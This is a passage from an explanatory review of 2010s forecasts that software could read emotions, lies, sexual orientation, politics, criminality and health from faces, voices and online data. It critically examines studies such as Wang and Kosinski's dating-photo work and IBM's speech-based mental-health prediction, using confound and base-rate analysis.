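Lie detection has the same requirements as emotion reading, and it also assumes that lying causes a distinctive emotion that liars can't hide. An honest traveller who is afraid of missing a flight, or of the police, may look as nervous as a dishonest one.

The largest programme used people instead of software. From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers nationwide to look for terrorists by their expressions and behaviour, under a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Ekman advised on it but later distanced himself from it, according to the Daily Herald.

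In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that SPOT officers had pulled aside about 152,000 passengers in a little over four years, including the trial period. About 1,100 of them (0.7%) were arrested, mostly over immigration status or outstanding warrants. In 2013 the office found that the TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme without establishing a scientific basis for it. It cited research in which people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and recommended limiting the programme's funding. In 2017 the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that the programme had encouraged racial profiling.

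The Department of Homeland Security also tested Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), which used sensors to measure heart rate, breathing and eye movements to try to detect "malintent", a plan to do harm. The department reported about 70% accuracy in laboratory tests, but volunteers in such tests only pretend to have bad intentions.

Even if FAST flagged 70% of attackers and cleared 70% of everyone else at an airport, it would be useless because attackers are so rare. If 10 of a million travellers were planning an attack, it would flag seven of them and 299,997 innocent people, so about one alert in 43,000 would be correct.

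The EU paid for a similar project, iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and held trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions through a webcam while software checked their faces for tiny movements that supposedly indicate lying. The developers had tested the lie detector on 32 people, found it about 75% accurate, and hoped to reach 85%. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered 16 questions truthfully. The software classified four of the answers as false, which is consistent with the developers' own accuracy figure, though one person's results prove little.

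At that error rate, a border post with 10,000 honest travellers a day would wrongly accuse about 2,500 of them if it judged each traveller once. The AI Act classes AI lie detectors for police and border authorities as high-risk, so authorities may use them subject to certain requirements.

### Language models and tests of emotional understanding

Language models have been more successful, mostly by reading words instead of faces. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In a typical question, a colleague takes credit for someone's work, and the test-taker must choose what that person is likely to feel or the best way to respond. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the studies that validated the tests. Late-2026 models are considerably stronger, so they would probably do at least as well.

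This is an advance on the face-reading software of the 2010s. Barrett and colleagues argued that the meaning of an expression depends on the situation, and language models are good at reasoning about situations. A model told about the stolen credit can guess that the colleague's smile at the next meeting isn't happy.

In these tests, however, the question already includes the relevant facts, which a camera in a meeting room would not have. The correct answers come from experts or from the agreement of earlier test-takers, so they record what a person would typically feel. The score doesn't show whether a model can tell what a particular person feels.

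Tests with pictures have the same weakness. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test shows the eye region of posed faces and asks which word describes the person's mental state. Elyoseph and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 26 and 27 out of 36 in two attempts, about the same as an average adult. The test's designers chose the correct words and kept only the pictures on which most judges agreed. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers match onlookers' judgments. Emotion software of the 2010s also learned to match such judgments, from labelled faces.

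## Can software tell sexuality, politics or criminality from a face?

In the 2010s, some researchers and companies also forecast that software would read lasting traits from a face at rest. Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist, made the best-known forecast in an interview with the Guardian in September 2017. According to The Week's *Stanford professor predicts futuristic face scans will be able to determine your political beliefs*, he expected a program to tell from photographs people's politics, their personality traits, "whether they have high IQs" and whether they were "predisposed to criminal behavior". He thought politics would be easiest to read in people on the far left or far right. Leithauser reported in *Facial-Recognition Technology Developments*, a notice for defence lawyers, that Kosinski also said an algorithm could easily spot a psychopath.

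A forecast like this can make one or more of three claims. One is a statistical link, meaning that software guesses a trait better than chance across many people. Another is a usable test, meaning that the software's verdict on one person is reliable enough to act on. The third is a biological cause, such as genes or hormones, that affects both the trait and the shape of the face. Kosinski predicted a usable test, because telling whether somebody has a high IQ means judging that person. By saying "predisposed" he hinted at a biological cause, although he also said that faces reflect life history and health.

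### The dating-site study

The interview followed a study of sexual orientation that Kosinski and his colleague Yilun Wang had released the week before. They collected more than 35,000 photographs of white Americans from a dating site and labelled them using the users' own statements that they were gay or straight. A neural network built to recognise individuals turned each cropped face into a numerical template. Wang and Kosinski then fitted a formula that used the template to estimate the probability that the person was gay, and tested it on faces they had not used to fit it.

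With one photograph per person, the software's AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. People who judged the same photographs scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women, where guessing would score 0.5. The Week wrongly reported that the software had correctly identified the orientation of 91% of men. An AUC of 0.91 means that when the software compared a gay man with a straight man, it rated the gay man as more likely to be gay 91% of the time.

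The exact figures are in some doubt. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports an anonymous re-analysis in which every AUC fell below 0.57 after the analysts reshuffled the data that Wang and Kosinski posted online. Gelman had not checked the re-analysis. Wang and Kosinski had also added noise to the posted data and removed some variables to protect the users, although they expected this to make only a minimal difference. The dispute matters less because two other researchers found a signal in photographs they had collected themselves.

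### Glasses, lighting and the source of the photographs

To explain what the software was responding to, Wang and Kosinski pointed out that gay men in their sample had, on average, narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and that lesbians had larger jaws than straight women. They linked these differences to a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and facial features.

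The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, with the psychologist Alexander Todorov, offered a simpler explanation in an online essay, which Leuner (2019) summarises in *A Replication Study*. In the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had published, they noticed eyeshadow on the straight woman but not on the gay woman, traces of glasses on both gay faces, and more facial hair on the straight man. They then asked 8,000 Americans about their grooming and habits, and the answers were consistent with these differences. For women, eight yes-or-no questions predicted sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.70, almost exactly what the software had achieved from one photograph.

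Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming couldn't fully explain their results, because the outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women, and grooming does little to change the shape of the jaw. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that the camera angle can change how that outline looks. A phone held low makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so a habit of taking selfies from a certain angle could be mistaken for a difference in bone structure.

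Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, tested several of these ideas on 20,910 dating photographs from many countries. He rebuilt Wang and Kosinski's software and also trained a much cruder program on faces blurred into five-by-five grids of coloured squares, too coarse to show an eye or a jaw.

| AUC for sexual orientation | Photos per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, Wang and Kosinski's photos | 1 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
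| Wang and Kosinski's software | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski's software | 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Leuner's version of it | 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner's version of it | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Leuner's program for blurred faces | 1 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The program given blurred faces did about as well as one that Leuner gave only the positions of the facial features, which scored 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women. Much of the signal was therefore in colour and brightness, at least in his photographs.

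Leuner's other tests gave more support to Wang and Kosinski. Straight men were more likely to have facial hair (57% against 44%), but the AUC hardly changed when he made the two groups equal, and the same was true of glasses. The angle of the head was only weakly related to sexual orientation, though he had already excluded photographs taken at steep angles, which would hide part of any such effect. He also tried portraits in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had each posed twice, once to look stereotypically gay and once to look stereotypically straight. His programs gave both portraits of each person the same label. This is weak evidence, because there were only six portraits and the program given only 25 coloured squares passed the test as well. Leuner acknowledged that the similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes may be the reason.

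Leuner's data had a confounding problem too. Every straight person's photograph came from one general dating site, while more than 90% of the gay users' photographs he downloaded came from two sites that cater only to gay men or only to gay women. Sites compress pictures differently, and Leuner suspected that software could detect the traces, so his programs may partly have been learning which website a picture came from.

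The two studies also disagree with each other. Wang and Kosinski's software worked better on men, while Leuner's worked better on women. The outline of the face was among the most informative features in the first study and among the least informative in the second. If hormones had shaped the faces, the results should have been more consistent, though the two samples differed in age and ethnicity.

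In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) masked dating photographs until only a thin border of background remained, and software still classified sexual orientation better than chance. It also beat chance using only three numbers, the average brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men.

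In *Author Note*, a long reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang count both Leuner's and Dawei Wang's studies as successful replications. They add that the cause of the signal matters little for privacy, because even if grooming and fashion explain everything, people make many of those choices unconsciously and the software still exposes them. Dawei Wang agreed that there was a risk, since blurring or masking a picture did not remove the signal.

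The reply holds for the photographs in these studies, but which other photographs are at risk depends on what the software detects. If it relies on bone structure, it should work on a passport photo or a still from a street camera. If it relies on lighting and camera habits, it works mainly on pictures that people take and choose themselves. On a dating site, those people have usually stated whom they want to meet. Kosinski and Wang say that their software did about as well on Facebook profile pictures, which widens the risk, but people choose those too.

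### What a flag would mean

A strong link between faces and a trait can still be a poor test of one person. Suppose the software's scores for gay men and straight men both follow bell curves of the same width. An AUC of 0.81 then means the centres of the curves are 1.24 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies about 73% of each group correctly.

Kosinski and Wang assume that 7% of men are gay. Among 1,000 men, 70 are gay, and the software flags 51 of them. It also flags 27% of the other 930, or 251 straight men. The precision is

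51 ÷ (51 + 251) = 17%

so about five straight men are flagged for every gay man. That is more than twice as good as picking men at random, and it is useless for deciding anything about any one of them.

Kosinski and Wang's own example uses a much stricter cut-off and the higher AUC of 0.91, which requires five photographs of each man. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, as were nine of the top ten. With a single photograph, the same bell curves imply about 30 of the top 100 and six of the top ten. Someone who wanted a short list of likely targets could get one, but it would miss nearly all the gay men in the group. These figures depend on the men's pictures resembling those on a dating site.

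### Politics

Kosinski's forecast about politics has the best evidence behind it. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), Kosinski applied face recognition software to pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and dating sites in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given pictures of a liberal and a conservative, the software correctly identified which was which in 72% of pairs. Human judges were right 55% of the time, and a 100-question personality questionnaire was 66% accurate. When Kosinski compared people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, the software's accuracy fell only to 69%.

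The 72% is an AUC of 0.72 expressed as a percentage. With the cut-off halfway between the two groups, that means classifying about two people in three correctly, compared with one in two by chance.

People had again chosen the photographs themselves, so the objection about grooming applied here too. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen, 2023) noted that nobody had yet mapped which parts of a picture led the software to call a face left-wing or right-wing. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023) tested whether the face itself mattered, using photographs taken under strict control in a laboratory. The 591 participants, mostly students, wore identical black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, shaved, and wiped their skin until a fresh wipe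 picked up no make-up. They pulled back their hair and relaxed their faces in front of a plain background.

The software's predictions still correlated with participants' answers about their politics after removing the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, at r = 0.22, compared with the equivalent of about 0.38 in the earlier result. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in political views and is equivalent to correctly picking the liberal in roughly 63% of liberal-conservative pairs. Part of the drop may come from the far smaller sample, as Kosinski and colleagues argue, and part from removing cues from beards, make-up and lighting. When they applied the formula to official portraits of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was 0.13, equivalent to picking correctly in about 57% of pairs.

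The paper's claim that people did as well as the software is weaker than it looks, because the figure for people, r = 0.21, is the highest of 15, one for each number of ratings that the researchers averaged. A single rating gave 0.02. Averaging 11 ratings gave 0.21, but only 145 faces had that many, and averaging 13 gave 0.02. Most of these figures are based on small numbers of faces, and picking the highest overstates how well the raters did.

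The link between politics and a scrubbed, expressionless face is real, but it is weak evidence about biology. Kosinski and colleagues list several ways it could arise. Genes might influence both. Strangers might treat people with large jaws as dominant, and those people might come to behave that way. Liberals and conservatives might also differ in habits that mark the skin, such as drinking or time in the sun. In their data the one visible difference was that liberals tended to have smaller lower faces, and that measurement alone predicted politics at only r = 0.11. The result for politicians could also arise because conservative voters prefer candidates who look a certain way.

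Kosinski and colleagues compare their figure with the correlation between job interviews and job success (0.20), and accept that the software cannot conclusively determine anyone's views. So the forecast about politics was right that faces and political views are statistically linked, but it overstated how well software could judge individuals. The software can help sort a million people into two groups with slightly different politics, which may be worth money to an advertiser.

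### Criminality

The forecast about criminality had a precedent in a paper that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, posted in November 2016. They trained four kinds of classifier on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, nearly half of them convicted criminals. Their best classifier flagged 89% of the convicts and 7% of the others. They also reported that law-abiding men's faces resembled one another more than criminals' faces did, and called this a law of "normality".

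After an outcry, Wu and Zhang (2016) disclosed in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* that the convicts' photographs were ordinary government identity portraits. Most of the non-convicts' photographs were portraits that employers, such as law firms and estate agents, had commissioned for their websites. A program could do well by distinguishing government portraits from company ones. Wu and Zhang had cropped out the clothes and tried to rule out differences between cameras, but they could not control for social class, and they guessed that accuracy would fall if they did.

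To defend the work, they assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and found that the programs could no longer separate the groups. This shows that the programs had not simply memorised a small set of faces, but it doesn't rule out confounding, because shuffling the labels also destroys any link between the label and the type of photograph. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) attributes the high accuracies in this field, up to 97% in one paper, to the same kind of confounding, in which something other than the face differed between the criminal and non-criminal pictures.

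Better photographs would not let software identify criminals, because there is no reliable record of who is one. A conviction records what a court decided, and Wu and Zhang conceded that treating it as the truth had been "a serious oversight". Kosinski and colleagues cite research showing that a defendant's face can influence the length of a prison sentence. If faces influence verdicts too, software trained on convictions will learn the courts' prejudices. A predisposition to crime is even harder to check, since no record lists people who were inclined to break the law but didn't.

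Wu and Zhang also did the base-rate sum themselves, to calm the public. They took 0.36% as the share of people who commit crimes in China, and found that a man flagged by their program would have a 4.39% chance of being a criminal:

(0.89 × 0.0036) ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.0439

As they said, this is a good argument against using the program, even if the 89% and 7% figures are accurate.

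Companies were less cautious. Faception, an Israeli start-up, claimed that its software could identify terrorists and paedophiles from their faces. Terrorists are so rare that nearly every alert would have been false, even if the software had been as accurate as Wu and Zhang's program appeared to be. The American "malintent" sensors had the same problem.

Kosinski and Wang cited Faception, and patent applications for similar products, as evidence that companies and governments already used such tools and that the public needed a warning. Inventors did file an application in 2012 for predicting personality and abilities from a person's picture, and Xerox was among the organisations that sought patents in this area. But a patent application shows what a company hopes to sell, not that the product works, and Kosinski's warning largely accepted these sellers' claims. The forecast about criminality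 is the clearest overestimate of the four, because even a statistical link between faces and criminality remains unproven.

### Personality, careers and intelligence

Psychologists usually measure personality with questionnaires that score five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In a 2020 study that Kosinski and colleagues cite as evidence for face-based inference, Kachur and colleagues trained neural networks on selfies from about 12,000 volunteers who had filled in such a questionnaire. The software's scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at about 0.24 on average. At that level, it could pick the more extraverted of two random people, for example, about 58% of the time. The volunteers took their own pictures, so the same doubts about grooming and lighting apply.

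In 2025 the economists Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue used software to estimate the Big Five personality traits from the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 people with business degrees. They found that the estimates helped predict the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay and their seniority.

This goes further than the studies of the 2010s, because pay and seniority can be checked. It is less certain that the software was reading personality. Recruiters see faces too, and Kosinski and colleagues review research linking the impressions that faces make to occupational success and income. If employers favour people who look conscientious, a program that detects the look will predict promotions even when the look is misleading. An employer who used the program to choose staff would repeat the favouritism and have data to justify it.

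Kosinski was right that faces and personality are linked, but software is still far from telling whether a given person has a trait. There is less evidence that it can infer intelligence from faces. When Kosinski and colleagues listed the sensitive traits that studies had inferred from faces, they included politics, personality and sexual orientation, but not intelligence or criminality. His 2013 work on intelligence used Facebook Likes rather than faces, and his later studies of faces dealt with politics. The IQ forecast is best scored as unfulfilled.

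### The charge of physiognomy

Many critics accused these researchers of reviving physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face. Leuner describes an ugly episode in its history, when scientists at Stellenbosch University in South Africa measured the bodies of 133 "coloured" men in 1937. Their work helped to establish "coloured" people as a separate racial group under the apartheid laws. Wu and Zhang had used "physiognomy" in their paper to translate a Chinese folk term, and regretted it.

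Kosinski and Wang accept that physiognomy rested on superstition and racism, and that its practitioners could not judge character accurately. They still maintain that modern science supports its main claim, that the face displays character to some extent. The words "to some extent" make this defensible, given the correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 in the most carefully taken photographs. But physiognomists claimed something stronger, that they could judge the person in front of them. That is also what Faception sold and the 2017 forecast described.

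Critics also argued that such work is dangerous whether or not it is sound. Morgan (2018), in *Michal Kosinski*, reported that an official of the Human Rights Campaign, an American gay rights group, called the dating-site study "junk science" that could help brutal regimes persecute people. Kosinski told Morgan that he had held the paper back for a year, and compared himself to someone warning that a flu virus is deadly. According to Leuner, Todorov objected that even talk of face-reading software might encourage repressive governments to try it.

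The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both feared what a government might do with the software. Leuner counted at least eight countries where homosexual acts carried the death penalty. If police there used a program whose flags are right 17% of the time, they could do great harm to both the gay men and the straight men it flagged. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use people's biometric data to infer their political opinions or sexual orientation, regardless of how accurate the systems are.

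## How much can software infer from a voice?

In January 2017 IBM forecast that within five years speech and writing would serve as "indicators of our mental health". Software would find early signs of mental illness, and of diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, in the way people talk and write, and patients would get daily assessments at home between visits to the doctor (IBM, 2017). New Atlas' *X-ray vision, hidden meanings and disease trackers* noted at the time that IBM's earlier five-year forecasts had produced mixed results, and suggested that five years might be too optimistic.

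The forecast's deadline was January 2022. One research clinic using such software might technically fulfil it, but daily checks at home imply use in ordinary medical care, which is a fairer test. The forecast also combined two kinds of evidence, the sound of a voice and the words a person chooses, and software has done much better with words.

### What a recording carries

The rate at which a speaker's vocal folds vibrate sets the pitch of the voice. The throat and mouth act roughly like a tube closed at one end and open at the lips, which strengthens some frequencies. The lowest of these is about c ÷ 4L, where c is the speed of sound (about 350 metres per second in warm, damp air) and L is the length of the tube. A man's vocal tract of 17.5 cm gives 500 Hz, and a woman's of 14.5 cm gives about 600 Hz.

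Software can usually tell men from women and children from adults, and can roughly guess age. Height is harder to estimate because vocal tract length varies only loosely with height among adults of the same sex. Vowels and rhythm reveal an accent, which often indicates where someone grew up. Illness can also change how a voice sounds, and Parkinson's disease, for instance, tends to make speech quieter and flatter. Software can analyse vocabulary, grammar and the order of ideas from a written transcript, without the voice.

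Rita Singh, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made some of the broadest claims about what can be inferred from the sound of a voice. She helped the US Coast Guard profile people who made hoax distress calls, and argued in a 2019 book that a voice carries traces of the speaker's body, health and surroundings. Even weak clues of this kind can together narrow a list of suspects, but they are much less useful for determining any one fact about a stranger, such as weight.

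Speech2Face, a program that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2019, drew a face from a few seconds of speech. The researchers trained it on millions of online video clips to learn which faces tend to go with which voices. The faces it drew often had about the right age, sex and ethnicity, but they were average faces, and the researchers said the program could not show what a particular speaker looked like. The language someone spoke could also mislead it about their ethnicity. Today's image generators could draw a sharper face, but the recording would still lack details such as the shape of the speaker's nose.

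### The psychosis studies behind the forecast

IBM said in 2017 that about 300 words were already enough to help clinicians estimate the probability of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. It cited a 2012 paper on measuring disordered speech in people who already had psychosis, which is easier than predicting who will develop it. *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues, 2015) was the main study of prediction, and its team included an IBM researcher.

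Bedi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 14 to 27 who had mild or early symptoms of psychosis, for about an hour each, and followed most of them for two and a half years. Five developed psychosis. The software worked from transcripts, turning each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measuring how similar each phrase was to the next. Somebody who jumps from the weather to a neighbour's dog without a link gets a low score at that point. To check the measure, the researchers shuffled sentences in chapters of *Moby Dick* and five other classics, and the more they shuffled, the lower the scores fell.

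Three features separated the groups: the most abrupt jump in the interview, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the person used words such as "which" and "that". Each participant became a point in a three-dimensional space. Bedi and colleagues drew the smallest shape without dents that enclosed the 29 people who had stayed well, and all five who became ill lay outside it. They reported 100% accuracy, against 79% for a prediction from clinicians' symptom ratings. (Predicting that nobody would become ill would have scored 85%.)

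The 100% accuracy figure is not a believable measure of prediction. Bedi and colleagues wrote that they left out one person at a time, redrew the shape around the remaining healthy people, and checked whether the missing person fell inside. But anyone at a corner of the shape falls outside it once it is redrawn without them, and a solid shape like this has at least four corners. The procedure they described would have misclassified at least four healthy people, so its accuracy could be at most 30 out of 34, or 88%. The review *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health* (2025) concluded that they had tested the software on the same people they had used to build it.

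Even a genuine result of five cases detected out of five would prove little, because by the usual statistical standard it is consistent with a test that catches only about half of the people who go on to develop psychosis.

Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), in *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth*, set out to repeat the work on transcripts that another team had collected. According to the 2022 review *Machine Learning and Non-Affective Psychosis*, the new formula was 83% accurate on the group used to develop it and 79% accurate on a separate group. The 79% figure is the best evidence that the method works.

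The test's usefulness depends on who takes it. Suppose it catches 79% of people who will become ill and clears 79% of those who won't. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which 29% to 36% of high-risk people developed psychosis within three years. If 30% of those tested will become ill, about 62% of the people flagged would be among them, which could help a clinic decide whom to see more often. Only about 1% of the general population ever develops schizophrenia. At that rate, fewer than 4% of flags would be right, so daily checks at home for the general population would mostly frighten healthy people.

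### What IBM and the regulators did next

IBM's progress note, *Evolving speech and AI as the window into mental health* (2018), reported "promising early results" and called them the tip of the iceberg. It also restated the forecast more cautiously. In 2017 IBM had said speech "will be used" as an indicator, but in November 2018 it described that forecast as saying professionals "could apply" AI to understand speech better.

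By November 2022, ten months after the deadline, little had changed. *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia*, a review published that month, said that automatic analysis of speech "might help" doctors to diagnose schizophrenia and predict psychosis, but that obstacles remained. Zhang and colleagues searched the literature again up to October 2025 and found 15 studies of people at risk, only three of which had tested prediction. The reported accuracies ranged from 79% to 100%, with the highest coming from Bedi's study.

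Studies that analyse the sound as well have had mixed results. In *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025) used 45-second recordings of 41 people in Singapore at high risk of psychosis, 12 of whom developed it. Those 12 spoke fewer words per minute and hesitated more than the people who recovered. Pitch and loudness did not differ significantly between the groups. The best model, which combined words and sound, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 85%, with a margin of error from 51% to 94%, so it may have been little better than guessing. Tan and colleagues concluded that short recordings might help to predict who recovers.

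The American company Kintsugi went furthest towards a medical test based on sound. It said it could detect signs of depression in 20 seconds of speech, whatever the words. In November 2025 its founder, Grace Chang, told advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the company would soon apply for authorisation. The FDA's summary of that meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), lists attention deficit disorder and autism among the conditions for which the agency had authorised diagnostic aids.

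Kintsugi closed about three months later. It never filed for FDA clearance, after four years of talks with the agency and $16 million of regulatory work, according to Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026). The FDA therefore never ruled on whether the test worked. Chang wrote in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company had "navigated the rigorous path" of FDA clearance, which readers could easily mistake for approval. Kintsugi published its models for anyone to use.

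Japan may be the first country to approve software of this kind, as a test for dementia. ExaWizards (2026), an AI company, announced in February that its subsidiary ExaMD was starting a trial of an app that assesses a person's thinking and memory from one minute of conversation. The company claims 95% accuracy in earlier research and hopes for approval by March 2027. The drug maker Shionogi and the AI company FRONTEO are aiming for approval of their own test in the same financial year, according to Pharma Japan's *FRONTEO/Shionogi Eye FY2026 Approval for AI-Powered Cognitive Test* (2025). The national trial register, jRCT, lists a 708-person study of a speech-based test called SDS-881, which was due to end in July 2026. The study compares the software's results with the judgments of a central panel of doctors and sets targets in advance for both false positives and false negatives, a far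 stronger design than any IBM had in 2017. Japan's device regulator had given SDS-881 priority, but its February 2026 list showed no approval (PMDA, 2026).

IBM's health forecast was too optimistic. Software can detect signs of illness in what people say, but nearly five years after the forecast's deadline, it is still a research tool for psychosis, and developers are still trying to get the first dementia tests into clinics.

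### Can software hear COVID-19?

In 2020, researchers began to report that software could detect COVID-19 from a cough recorded on a phone. By July 2022 there were 93 papers on detecting the disease from sound, and in 44 of them the reported score, usually an AUC, was above 0.90. A free test that anyone could take at home would have been very valuable, so the British government paid for a proper check of whether the software worked.

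For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 adults in England, of whom 23,514 had tested positive on a laboratory swab. Volunteers coughed, breathed out sharply and read aloud the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". When the researchers randomly split the volunteers into one group for training the software and another for testing it, the best program scored an AUC of 0.846 and did better on the sentence than on the coughs.

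The result was misleading because of how people joined the study. Many came through the national testing service, which mostly tested people who already felt ill. Others came from a survey that swabbed a random sample of the public, most of whom did not have the virus. The infected volunteers were much more likely to have symptoms than the uninfected ones, so a program could do well by detecting who sounded ill, whatever the cause.

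To remove this confounding, Coppock and colleagues built a test group of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched one to one on sex, age band, how they had joined the study, and reported symptoms such as a cough or a blocked nose. The AUC fell to 0.619, which removed about two-thirds of the program's advantage over guessing. Training the program on matched people as well raised the AUC only to 0.635.

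A second test asked whether the recordings added anything to a questionnaire about symptoms, age and similar details.

| Test group | AUC from audio | AUC from questionnaire | AUC from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers split at random | 0.846 | – | – |
| Infected and uninfected people matched | 0.619 | – | – |
| Simulated general population | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| Another team's volunteers (coughs) | 0.68 | 0.81 | – |

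The questionnaire outperformed audio both times. Adding audio to the questionnaire helped slightly in the simulated population, but not enough to make the combination clearly better in practice.

Under the same bell-curve assumption used for the dating-site photographs, an AUC of 0.619 means the software classifies about 58% of each group correctly. If 2% of people with the same symptoms were infected, a person the software flagged would have a 2.8% chance of having the virus. These figures may overstate how well the software detects the virus, since Coppock and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining signal came from differences they had not measured, such as background noise. Their attempts to settle this were inconclusive.

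Coppock and colleagues did not re-test most of the systems that had made headlines. They mainly used their own programs, and the one outside program they ran scored 0.66 on coughs. But they reproduced the kind of high score earlier papers had reported and showed where most of it came from. The 93 papers needed the same check. A better audio model would not have fixed the problem, because it would also have been better at finding the wrong clue.

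The swab made this check possible. Depression has no equivalent test, and developers such as Kintsugi compare their software with clinical interviews, so it is harder to find out whether a voice test detects the illness or something that goes along with it.

### Emotion in phone calls

Call centres have used software designed to detect emotion in speech since the 2010s. Companies such as Cogito, which grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold programs that tracked pitch, pace and interruptions during a call and prompted the agent to slow down or sound more sympathetic.

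Tan and colleagues note that people's pitch tends to rise when they are happy and fall when they are sad. But it also rises when they are angry or trying to be heard over traffic, so software can more easily detect that a caller has become agitated than tell why. As with faces, testers can usually check the software only against onlookers' opinions or actors' performances.

A phone call has an advantage over a photograph because software can compare a caller's voice with the same person's voice two minutes earlier, which removes most of the differences between people. A claim that a caller has started speaking louder and faster is easy to check and may be all a supervisor needs. It remains unproven that a device can identify a stranger's feelings from a few seconds of speech.

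No dated forecast about voices alone was as prominent as those about faces. Gartner's 2018 forecast about emotion-reading devices covered both microphones and cameras, and it overshot for both.

### The voice as a password

Recognising who is speaking has gone much better, and forecasts that software would be able to do it came true. Software compares voice templates much as it compares face templates. By 2020 the best research programs made errors in about 1% of comparisons on a standard test built from celebrity interviews.

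Nahamoo (2011) made a more ambitious forecast in *IBM 5 in 5*, predicting that within five years faces, irises, voices and even DNA would replace user names and passwords. A customer would get money from a cash machine by "simply speaking your name and looking into the camera". David Nahamoo, IBM's chief technology officer for speech, was more careful in Speech Technology's *Voice Biometrics Poised for Takeoff*. He said it would "take some time" to fit the technology into business, and recommended also asking callers random questions, which, like a password, test what the caller knows.

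HSBC offered voiceprints to its British telephone customers in 2016, the year IBM's forecast fell due, and other large banks also adopted them. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin brother got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice. The twin could see balances but not withdraw money.

With voice cloning, fooling a voice check no longer takes a twin who is good at mimicry. A cloning program learns to reproduce the features that make a voice recognisable, which are largely the features that a voiceprint measures. By 2023 research systems could clone a voice from about three seconds of speech. That February a Vice journalist used a cheap commercial service to clone his own voice and got past the voice check at Lloyds Bank, a large British bank. In 2024 OpenAI, which had built a program that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech, urged banks to phase out voice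 authentication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints but that some banks still accepted them.

A telephone line makes the problem worse. A phone that unlocks with a face can use its sensors to check that a real head is in front of it, but a bank receives only sound, from a source the caller controls. Many people's voices are also available online, in videos and podcasts, and customers can't easily change their voices the way they can replace a lost password.

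The password forecast went too far. Biometrics became an everyday way to unlock a phone, mostly with fingerprints and faces, but people still had plenty of passwords in 2016 and still do in 2026. Nahamoo was right that software would learn to recognise a voice, but his forecast did not include the possibility that it would also learn to produce one.

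## Did online data reveal personality and steer votes as forecast?

In the 2010s, people often merged two forecasts about online data, such as the years of choices a Facebook account can hold. Researchers forecast that software would infer private traits from what people did online. Political consultants and many of their critics forecast that anyone who knew those traits could steer how people voted. Software did learn to infer many traits, some very well, but knowing them has so far given persuaders only a small advantage.

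### How Likes reveal traits

Michal Kosinski studied Facebook Likes at Cambridge before he began studying faces. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had taken a personality test through a Facebook app and shared their profiles.

The researchers started with a table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things to Like, such as a band or a film. A cell held 1 if the person had Liked the thing and 0 if not. Only about 0.3% of the cells held a 1, so a formula with a separate weight for every column would have fitted many chance patterns in the sample. They therefore used singular-value decomposition, which replaces columns that tend to go together with a few combined scores. For example, if people who Like one country singer also tend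 to Like others and rodeos, one score can replace all those columns. This left each person with 100 scores.

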